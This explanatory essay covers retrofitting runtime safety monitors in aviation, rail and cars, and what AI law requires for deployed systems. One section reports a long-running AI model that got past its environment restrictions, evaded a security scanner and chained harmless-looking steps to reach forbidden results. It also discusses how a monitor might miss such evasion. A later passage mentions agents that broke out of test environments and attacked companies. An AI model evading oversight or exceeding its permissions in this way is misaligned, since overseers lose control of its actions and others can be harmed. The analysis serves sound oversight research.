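According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force Research Laboratory focused on aircraft whose flight control computers could take additional software. The retrofit still took a long time. Griffin and colleagues date the first version to the mid-1980s and a demonstration on an ordinary F-16 to 1998. The fleet would then have needed new hardware, which was too expensive. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 supplied suitable hardware, so the retrofit mainly required new software, and the system entered service in 2014.

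The engineers also limited how much of the system had to meet the highest standard. The part that commands the recovery runs in the flight control computer, which has backup channels. The map and the path prediction can run on ordinary computers without backups, because the flight control computer first runs additional checks on whether they are working well enough for a recovery.

Older F-16s had analogue flight controls and therefore no software to modify. Changing the circuits would have meant repeating extensive flight-safety tests, and a new digital computer would have cost too much, so the engineers put a digital card in the spare slot in each of the old computer's four redundant branches. The cards add their commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before these reach the old circuits. To override the pilot, the cards send signals that cancel the pilot's. The circuits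 that keep the aircraft stable remain unchanged, which limits how much the engineers have to certify again.

This solution still takes a lot of work on each aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan's older F-16s may not all have the system until 2028, although a 2021 contract covered it. Taiwan asked for faster installation after losing an aircraft in January 2026. Auto GCAS might not have saved that aircraft, because the pilot had reported a computer fault that hid his altitude and flight path. The monitor may need some of the same data.

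Other military services are still adding the system to aircraft in service. The U.S. Navy will begin installing it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon fit it to its F-16s.

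### When someone else controls the model

The Air Force could open up its own aircraft, but many companies that use AI agents have only an interface to a model on the developer's servers. They send it text and receive text or tool calls. If a company's own software carries out the calls, the company can put a gate in front of them without the developer's help. But it can't intercept calls to tools that run on the developer's servers. It also can't fit a linear probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. It may see only a summary of the model's reasoning.

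The company also can't easily judge whether a monitor is independent of the system it checks. If it buys a second model as a monitor, it usually doesn't know how much the two models' training data overlap. The company may not control updates either. If the developer replaces the model behind the interface, the old monitor will be monitoring a different system.

The developer can read the model's activations and stop an answer halfway, but it knows less than the company using the system about the consequences of an action. The same delete command may remove a temporary file at one company and the only copy of the accounts at another. It would therefore be best for the developer to watch for dangerous content and for the company to check actions against what it knows about its own files and accounts.

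If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download and run the model. This helps operators who want a monitor, because they can read the model's activations and keep the same version for as long as they like. But operators can also run the model without a monitor, and the developer can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is no substitute, since operators can retrain it.

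Only third parties can still intercept what such models do. A bank can limit an agent's payments whatever model the agent uses, and a cloud company can shut down a program that attacks other computers. Neither would notice a manipulative message that someone generated on a private computer.

### Why every update calls for a new test

Even a well-placed monitor can lose coverage when the monitored system changes, because training changes which mistakes the system makes. For this reason, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls one alternative to measuring accidents directly "illusory", though it would take much less testing. In this alternative, a carmaker measures coverage only once and, after each update, combines it with a new failure rate for the driving software to calculate the accident rate.

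They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five stages of its training. The monitor was one fixed rule throughout. It measured the distance and relative speed of objects ahead with lidar, which the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close.

Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lowest level had 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both. The researchers first recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed the same trip with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and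 kept it from reaching the dangerous situation, and they could not have told whether the monitor would have handled it.

At the lowest traffic level, the network alone crashed 0.50 times per kilometre at stage two and 0.29 times at stage five. The monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57 in the same period. The averages over all four traffic levels were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
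|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.174 |

The monitor made every version safer. But between stages two and five, the crash rate fell by about 31% without the monitor and rose by 13% with it. A prediction that assumed unchanged coverage would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage five, but the actual rate was 0.174.

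A drop in coverage doesn't by itself make a car less safe. Suppose an old version has 100 dangerous failures over a certain distance, and the monitor catches 75 of them, leaving 25 crashes. If an update removes 50 of those 75 failures and changes nothing else, coverage falls from 75% to 50%, but there are still 25 crashes. If the update also introduces five new failures that the monitor misses, there are 30 crashes, even though the software's failures have fallen from 100 to 55. The crash rate in the experiment must have risen because the later network had more failures per kilometre that the monitor couldn't handle. The rate of missed failures is therefore the figure to track after an update.

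The monitor had its own sensor and contained no machine learning, so it met two of the usual conditions for independence, but its coverage still fell. Its false alarm rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% between the first and last stages in the two settings with more vehicles. If each of the simulator's ten steps per second counts as one check, as the paper's description suggests, a monitor with a 0.8% rate would brake for a false alarm about every 12 seconds, which drivers wouldn't accept.

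Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to real cars. The simulated car was still extremely unsafe when they stopped training it, which allowed them to count many crashes. They also ignored accidents that needless braking might cause. All five versions came from a single course of training, so the experiment can't show how common such setbacks are. It does show that they can happen, and the researchers argue that a safety case can't simply assume they won't.

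They conclude that developers must assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. Developers can start by replaying old failures, which takes little effort and lets them reject a bad update without further testing. They also need new trips, because an update that handles the old failures may have introduced new ones. An operator who uses someone else's model would need advance notice of each update and would need to be able to stay on the old version until the tests are complete.

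### A monitor added to a long-running agent

AI developers have begun to fit monitors to models already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on one task for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During limited use inside the company, it got past the restrictions on its working environment and evaded a security scanner. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company withdrew the model.

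The existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, and the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

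OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a "small set" of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases, the share caught or the rate of false stops. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the model's actions are somewhat random.

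OpenAI also reports that it observed no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI presumably relies partly on the monitor to notice evasions, so it may not have seen those the monitor missed. It had also retrained the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the monitor. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues is another reason for caution, since the retrained model may make mistakes that were not in the replayed cases.

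The fallback depends on the user's judgment. A user who has seen many needless pauses may let the model continue after the next one without looking closely, much as pilots came to ignore cockpit warnings. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt less. A pause also comes too late if the model does something irreversible before the pattern becomes clear.

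OpenAI discloses almost nothing about the monitor's independence. It doesn't say whether the monitor is a language model, whether it is related to the model it watches, whether anyone outside the company has tested it, or what prevents the agent from interfering with it. These details matter because OpenAI warns that a capable long-running model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

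## Retrofit deadlines in aviation, rail and road transport

The US Air Force and OpenAI fitted their monitors by choice. A *dated mandate* requires a monitor to be fitted by a set date, and its effect depends on whom the law binds. American transport law has used four kinds of requirement. A standard for new products binds manufacturers but does not cover products they have already sold. A refit duty requires the owners of a whole fleet to change equipment they already use. A recall requires a manufacturer to repair products it has sold, but only after someone has found a defect. A condition on permission to operate bars operators from using equipment that lacks the monitor.

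### A duty to refit the railways

In September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave many passenger and freight railroads until the end of 2015 to install *positive train control* (PTC).

The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes that the Act defines PTC by what it does, not in technical terms. A PTC system must stop a train before it hits another train, derails from excessive speed, enters a work zone or runs through a switch set the wrong way. In a typical system, a computer in the locomotive stores a map of the track and its speed limits, and receives the settings of the signals and switches ahead by radio. The computer continually calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes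 if the driver ignores a warning. PTC is therefore a runtime safety monitor that overrides a human driver.

The radio link is necessary because trains take so long to stop. Suppose a freight train travels at 22 m/s, or about 50 mph, and its brakes slow it by 0.2 m/s². It needs

22² / (2 · 0.2) = 1,210 m.

No sensor on the locomotive can reliably detect a red signal or a misplaced switch that is more than a kilometre away and often around a bend. The railroads therefore had to equip the track and their control centres as well as the trains.

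### Why the railroads missed the deadline

When Congress set the 2015 deadline for positive train control (PTC), Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, already used a similar system on part of its busiest route, but the freight railroads had done little more than run trials. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, found that almost all railroads were adding PTC on top of their existing equipment. Only one of the four major freight railroads it examined still expected to finish on time.

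The hardest requirement was that positive train control (PTC) had to work across company boundaries. American railroads often run trains on each other's tracks, and GAO explains that a "tenant" train must operate seamlessly on the "host" railroad's equipment. A commuter railroad could finish its own work and still not comply because a freight company that used its track had not equipped its locomotives. The railroads also needed thousands of radio masts, but in 2013 they had to stop putting them up while the Federal Communications Commission worked out how to review the masts' effect on historic and tribal sites.

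GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) attributed the delays to many connected problems arising from the "breadth and complexity" of PTC. Of the 29 railroads that GAO reviewed, 20 expected to finish one to five years late, three could give no date, and one was exempt because its trains ran slowly. The other five expected to have PTC running on their own tracks in time, although other companies' trains might still keep them from operating it fully.

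Congress then had to choose between moving the date and letting the railroads stop. A U.S. Senate committee chairman later recalled reports that no railroad could meet the deadline and that many were considering stopping service. Freight companies had warned that they would refuse passenger trains and dangerous chemicals on lines without PTC, since running them there would be illegal. The penalty for missing the deadline was hard to enforce because it would have hurt commuters and water-treatment plants as much as the railroads.

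In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware, acquired the radio frequencies and begun using or demonstrating the system on part of their network. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had to grant the extension to any railroad that met these conditions and asked for it. The conditions gave the FRA intermediate steps to check before the final date. The 2008 Act had included few such steps.

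Some railroads struggled to meet even these conditions. Three months before the 2018 deadline, nine commuter railroads were at risk of not qualifying for an extension. GAO reported that only one passenger railroad had applied by then, and that the FRA's plans for dealing with violators were unclear. Four railroads finished by the end of 2018. Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020) reports that almost all of the 42 railroads then covered received extensions.

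A year later, more than three-quarters were testing PTC on their own tracks or already operating it, but only 7 of the 31 that had to make it work with other railroads had done so. Software faults and supplier shortages became more serious as the last deadline approached, because the railroads all needed help at the same time. On 29 December 2020, five years after the first deadline, the FRA announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

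### What the railroads got for the money

Those 57,536 miles are only about 40% of the American rail network. The law covers main lines with regular passenger trains, and main lines on which the largest freight companies carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The FRA can exempt some lightly used or slow lines. In Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018), the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, objected that about 60% of the network would stay unprotected, including 14,000 miles of Amtrak's main lines. PTC also does little to prevent collisions with cars at level crossings or between trains moving at very low speed.

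The NTSB counted 22 serious accidents due to human error between 2008 and 2018, which killed 29 people, injured more than 500 and caused $190 million in damage. Some would not have happened if positive train control (PTC) had been running on time. In December 2017, for example, a passenger train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a curve far too fast. A U.S. Senate committee later described the derailment as an accident that PTC could prevent.

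The money might still have saved more lives elsewhere. In 2010 the FRA estimated that PTC would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and produce safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, about a twentieth of the cost. If PTC had prevented all 29 deaths in those ten years and went on saving lives at the same rate, even the lower cost estimate would come to more than $160 million per life saved, leaving aside injuries and damage. Congress set the requirement within weeks of a disaster, although the FRA had already reported in 1994 that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost.

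### Airliners that may not fly without a warning system

In August 1986 an Aeroméxico airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Congress responded in 1987 by requiring airliners with more than 30 passenger seats to have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II by the end of 1991. The FAA made TCAS II a condition for operating these aircraft, so an airline may own one without TCAS II but may not fly passengers in it.

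TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with the aircraft's identity and height. It uses the replies to determine each aircraft's distance, height and closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest. Two airliners flying towards each other at 240 m/s each close at 480 m/s, so when they are 12 km apart they have 25 seconds left. TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that they don't give both crews the same instruction.

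This makes TCAS largely independent of air traffic control, since a controller's mistake doesn't affect its calculations. But it relies on the other aircraft's transponder. In September 2006 a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting hit a Boeing 737 over Brazil. Neither crew received a warning, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

In 1989 Congress extended the TCAS deadline by two years, to the end of 1993, so that airlines could install it in stages. Airliners with 10 to 30 seats needed only a simpler version, which shows traffic but gives no instructions, by the end of 1995. Large airliners therefore had TCAS about six years after the law, half the time railroads took to install PTC. Airlines could install TCAS in one aircraft at a time during maintenance. Each installation was useful immediately because most nearby aircraft already had transponders, whereas PTC on a locomotive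 was of no use until the track had equipment too.

Another reason is that TCAS normally leaves the flying to the pilots. It needs a processor, antennas and a display, but no way to intercept the controls, which was the part that took decades with Auto GCAS. The disadvantage is that pilots can disregard it, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb but obeyed a controller who told them to descend. The crew of an approaching cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

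Terrain warnings have the same limitation. Since the 1970s the FAA has required large airliners to carry a warning device that measures the height above the ground directly below, so it may warn too late if a mountain rises steeply ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The crew responded to the warning about twelve seconds before impact but left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the climb.

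A newer type compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, much as Auto GCAS does, so it can detect terrain ahead. It warns pilots to pull up but doesn't do it for them. In 2000 the FAA made this type compulsory for turbine-powered airliners, from March 2002 for newly built aircraft and from March 2005 for those already in service. The earlier deadline for new aircraft stopped the number of unequipped aircraft from growing while airlines retrofitted the old ones.

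Designers may also leave deliberate gaps in a mandatory monitor. TCAS does not issue climb or descend instructions when an aircraft is near the ground, because descending there would be dangerous and needless alarms would be frequent. In January 2025, an airliner landing in Washington collided with an Army helicopter at a height of about 300 feet, killing 67 people. TCAS had alerted the airliner's pilots to the helicopter, but at that height it could not issue instructions for avoiding it.

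### Automatic braking for new cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when the car is about to crash and the driver has not reacted. The first deadline for installing it widely was voluntary. According to Shepardson (2025), 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all their new vehicles in the United States by 2022, and by late 2023 each had equipped at least 95% of them. Critics objected that a promise to install the system does not ensure that it works.

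In the infrastructure law of 2021, Congress required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. It applies to cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

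The speed makes this much harder than the earlier braking example. At 62 mph, or 27.7 m/s, a car with the same brakes and delay needs

0.3 · 27.7 + 27.7² / (2 · 6) ≈ 72 m

to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It must start braking 2.6 seconds before it would reach the vehicle, when an attentive driver might still be planning to change lanes. A system that waits for the driver will sometimes crash, and one that doesn't will make false stops.

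Carmakers have argued that the standard gets this balance wrong, and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it. In November 2024 the agency made small changes, such as clarifying the rules for warning signals and correcting an error in a pedestrian test (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association went to court in January 2025. A month later, after the change of administration, the government asked for the case to be paused while it reviewed the rule.

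NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It puts the cost at $354 million a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. That is about $1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented, and far less than for PTC. This assumes carmakers can meet the standard at that cost, which they dispute.

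### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA published *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite its headline, the announcement describes a proposed rule, under which the deadline "would shift" to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Land Line's *NHTSA* and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* present the new dates as settled, but the legal deadline remains September 2029 until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

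NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed current systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so a company that could not honestly certify a model would have to stop selling it. The notice mentions this risk and says carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale.

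The safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the delay especially odd because the same government department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The tests of 2025 models only partly support NHTSA. They show that today's cars would often fail, but the standard gives manufacturers four more years, and manufacturers have less reason to improve a system early if they expect the deadline to move.

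NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking. These data matter most for lorries because their false stops can be especially dangerous. Land Line reports that drivers have blamed false activations on bridge shadows and on guardrails in curves. NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner lorries, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

### Why older cars are exempt

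FMVSS 127 regulates what manufacturers may build and sell. The owner of a 2028 car does not have to add anything to keep driving it or to sell it second-hand. This limit comes from the federal law on vehicle safety standards, which largely stops applying to a car once somebody has bought it for use on the road. Lawmakers could change this, but retrofits would be expensive. Many older cars lack suitable sensors, and some have no way for a computer to apply the brakes, so a garage would have to install whatever was missing.

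The standard will therefore spread only as fast as people replace their cars. Suppose owners replace a twentieth of all cars each year, oldest first. Ten years after the deadline, half the cars on the road would still predate the standard. A two-year delay would exempt another tenth of the cars until their owners scrapped them. But under a refit duty, every train eventually gets the equipment, even if the deadline is delayed.

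Commercial vehicles are an exception, because a separate federal agency regulates the companies that operate them. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) proposes a standard for manufacturers and would require operators to keep the system in working order. But it would not require AEB on lorries built before the standard, and neither agency has made it final.

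### The recall of two million Teslas

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must tell owners about a safety defect and repair it free of charge. Such a recall can cover cars already on the road, but a car does not normally count as defective merely because it lacks a function that no standard required when it was built.

Tesla's Autosteer, part of its Autopilot system, keeps the car in its lane while the driver is supposed to act as both monitor and fallback, watching the road and taking over if something goes wrong. The car checks that the driver is paying attention, mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas approached emergency scenes with driver assistance on and hit vehicles there. The agency came to suspect that the car's checks on the driver were too weak.

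Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but in December 2023 announced a recall of about 2.03 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla sent the remedy, a software update, over the internet. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on Autosteer, and could suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. No other mandate described here reached so many vehicles so quickly, because the cars already had the sensors, the controls and a channel for updates.

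The speed of the update is not evidence that it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. At the same time it opened a "recall query" into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and the agency soon identified 20 such crashes. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

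Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed. To judge whether it did, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had driven with Autosteer before and after the update, and how many crashes involved an inattentive driver. But letting drivers undo part of the remedy is a weakness whatever the crash rate, because the driver is the one being monitored.

### How the law shaped the deadlines

| Mandate | Who must act | First deadline | Latest deadline | What the system does |
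|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Railroads, for trains and track in use | End of 2015 | End of 2020 | Stops the train |
| TCAS II | Airlines, as a condition for flying | End of 1991 | End of 1993 | Tells pilots to climb or descend |
| Terrain warning (2000 rule) | Airlines, as a condition for flying | March 2002 for new aircraft | March 2005 for older ones | Tells pilots to pull up |
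| FMVSS 127 | Carmakers, for new cars only | September 2029 | September 2031 proposed | Applies the brakes |
| Tesla recall | Tesla, for cars already sold | Update began in December 2023 | None for proving that it works | Warns the driver and can suspend Autosteer |

The deadlines slipped most where the required technology did not yet work at the scale the law demanded. Congress gave the railroads seven years to build a system that nobody had operated across the whole industry, and they needed twelve. Nearly every new car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it does not perform as well as the standard requires. NHTSA first proposed a lead time of three years, then adopted five and now proposes seven. To judge how long an industry will need, a legislator would need to know whether any product already passes the intended test, not just that the technology exists.

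Legislators can reduce the harm of a late retrofit by restricting operation until it is finished. After a collision at Naperville, Illinois, killed 45 people in 1946, the US federal regulator required passenger trains without automatic stopping or cab signals to stay below 80 mph. The rule took effect at the end of 1951, and many railroads chose to run more slowly instead of buying the equipment. In May 2015 a passenger train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, and eight people died. The FRA then ordered Amtrak to use its existing signals to enforce lower speeds before such curves, without waiting for PTC. Such limits protect people immediately and give the operator a reason to finish the retrofit, since it loses speed or business every month until the monitor is installed.

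Exemptions make deadlines easier to meet but can remove protection where it is needed. The extra year for small carmakers affects few vehicles. The PTC exemptions covered long stretches of line that passenger trains use. Airliners with 10 to 30 seats got a simpler TCAS, which shows crews nearby traffic but gives no instruction to climb or descend.

The laws also differ in how much they leave to engineers. The PTC law specifies a function, and railroads met it with several different systems. They could use equipment they already had, but the systems were harder to connect. FMVSS 127 also specifies a function. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, allows "various sensor technologies" and requires cars to pass track tests. The TCAS mandate comes closest to specifying a design, because airlines must install equipment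 that follows a detailed technical standard. Units from different makers therefore react to each other predictably, but improvements come slowly. After Überlingen, engineers revised the logic so that TCAS could better reverse its instructions if one crew disobeyed. European regulators then had to issue a new mandate, which gave aircraft already in service until December 2015 to install the revision.

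None of these mandates expressly forbids a learned monitor. In practice, TCAS II uses fixed rules because its technical standard specifies the algorithms that determine when it issues a climb instruction. PTC compares a train's speed with a braking curve, which requires no training data. A ban on learned components could defeat the purpose of the AEB standard, since cars commonly use neural networks to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Under FMVSS 127, a carmaker may use such a network without proving anything about the network itself, provided that the car passes the tests. Aviation certifiers demand much more of critical software, and track tests cannot show how often the network will miss a pedestrian on an ordinary road.

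## What AI law requires of systems already deployed

Legislators have begun to set dates for AI systems too, but none of the AI laws described here requires anyone to add an independent monitor to a system already in use. The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of systems but exempts many older ones.

### Which older systems the EU exempts

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as selecting job applicants or protecting a water supply. Others are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as lifts. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended Article 111 is the Act's *transitional clause*, which determines how the Act applies to systems already on the market:

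| Type of system | On the market before | What Article 111 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by the end of 2030 |
| High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, until its design changes significantly |
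| High-risk and intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

A private company can therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a supplier that built a similar tool for a ministry has until August 2030 to make it comply. The original Act exempted only high-risk systems that went on sale before August 2026. By postponing the requirements, the EU also exempted systems that go on sale in the following 16 months, or 24 months for regulated products. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev.

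Defenders of such clauses usually argue that a supplier could not have designed a product to meet rules that didn't yet apply. The Omnibus's preamble also cites delays in the technical standards companies need for compliance. American law similarly exempts older cars from the automatic braking standard. But unlike cars, which wear out, software can run for as long as somebody maintains the computers. Because a significant design change ends the exemption, suppliers also have a reason to leave an old system unchanged.

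By August 2027, older general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must meet the same requirements as new ones. Developers must document every model. For the most capable models, they must also evaluate and reduce risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard, but the Act itself doesn't require this.

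### A pressure monitor that is later retrained

The Act's preamble mentions systems that monitor water pressure as possible safety components. Suppose that in June 2027 a private water company buys a neural network that monitors the pressure in its pipes and closes valves when a main is about to burst. The network is a learned monitor and a high-risk AI system, because it protects a water supply. It went on the market before 2 December 2027, so as long as nobody changes it significantly, the company can use it for decades without the high-risk requirements applying.

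In March 2029 the supplier retrains the network on two more years of pressure readings, leaving its structure and purpose unchanged. The preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the supplier did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. This network never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. The supplier could argue that retraining is routine maintenance. An authority could reply that retraining changes which bursts the network misses, much as Terrosi and colleagues found that training changed which crashes their monitor could prevent. Courts have not had a chance to settle the point, since the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

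If the supplier instead retrains the network to control the pumps as well, the network's purpose has changed and the exemption almost certainly ends. A network built for a city's water department has to comply by August 2030 whether or not anyone retrains it.

The same uncertainty could discourage retrofits. Adding an independent monitor to an exempt system might count as a significant design change, and the supplier would then have to bring the whole system into compliance. A separate device that can only close valves probably doesn't count as such a change, but a cautious supplier may still decide not to add one. Legislators could remove the problem by stating that adding a safeguard does not end the exemption.

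### The stop button and the fail-safe

For high-risk systems that must comply, Articles 14 and 15 come closest to requiring a monitor. Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

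Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A supplier could therefore comply by adding a runtime safety monitor with a fallback, or by other methods.

Together, the two articles require much less than an independent monitor. Article 14 relies on a person to notice the danger in time, a weakness it shares with any shutdown switch. Article 15 makes the fail-safe optional and doesn't require it to be separate from the system it protects. In the water company's case, a supplier could comply with a screen that shows the network's decisions, an employee who watches the screen, and a button that returns the valves to manual control. If a faulty sensor caused the network to miss a drop in pressure, a screen showing the same sensor's readings would not help the employee notice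 it.

Article 14 requires a double check in one case. When police use a remote biometric system to identify someone, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act could also have specified how many automatic monitors a system needs and that they must work separately.

### Two duties that apply from December 2026

The EU has nevertheless set a deadline for changing AI systems already in use, like the deadline for refitting American trains. Companies that put generators of text, images, audio or video on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The mark helps people recognise synthetic content, but it doesn't prevent a system from producing harmful content.

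A ban that took effect on the same day comes closer to requiring a monitor. It concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier may not market a system if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" that reliably prevent it. Article 111's exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover the Act's bans.

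The supplier of an image generator could comply by running a classifier that checks each request and finished image and blocks the forbidden ones. That classifier would be a runtime safety monitor, almost certainly a learned one. But the supplier could also comply by removing such images from the training data and training the generator to refuse. The ban specifies the outcome and lets the supplier choose the method and decide whether any monitor is independent.

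### California's order and report

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would curtail innovation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

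He changed his position after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies in 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws within two months. According to Random Lengths News, he asked them how to create a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works, and how to place such organisations inside the developers' offices.

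The order also sped up work on two new laws. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 deals with the standards that auditors apply. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that would set up a commission by July 2027 to write those standards. The commission's stricter standards would have to include criteria for whether a system in operation needs "ongoing monitoring". An auditor could then conclude that a model needs a monitor, but the developer would not become liable merely for failing to meet a standard. Neither law requires companies to use auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

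The recommendations appeared in November as an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, from the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters lists proposals that would:

- require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down;
- license the independent verifiers, with the power to withdraw a licence;
- consider letting the state assign verifiers to companies;
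- shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

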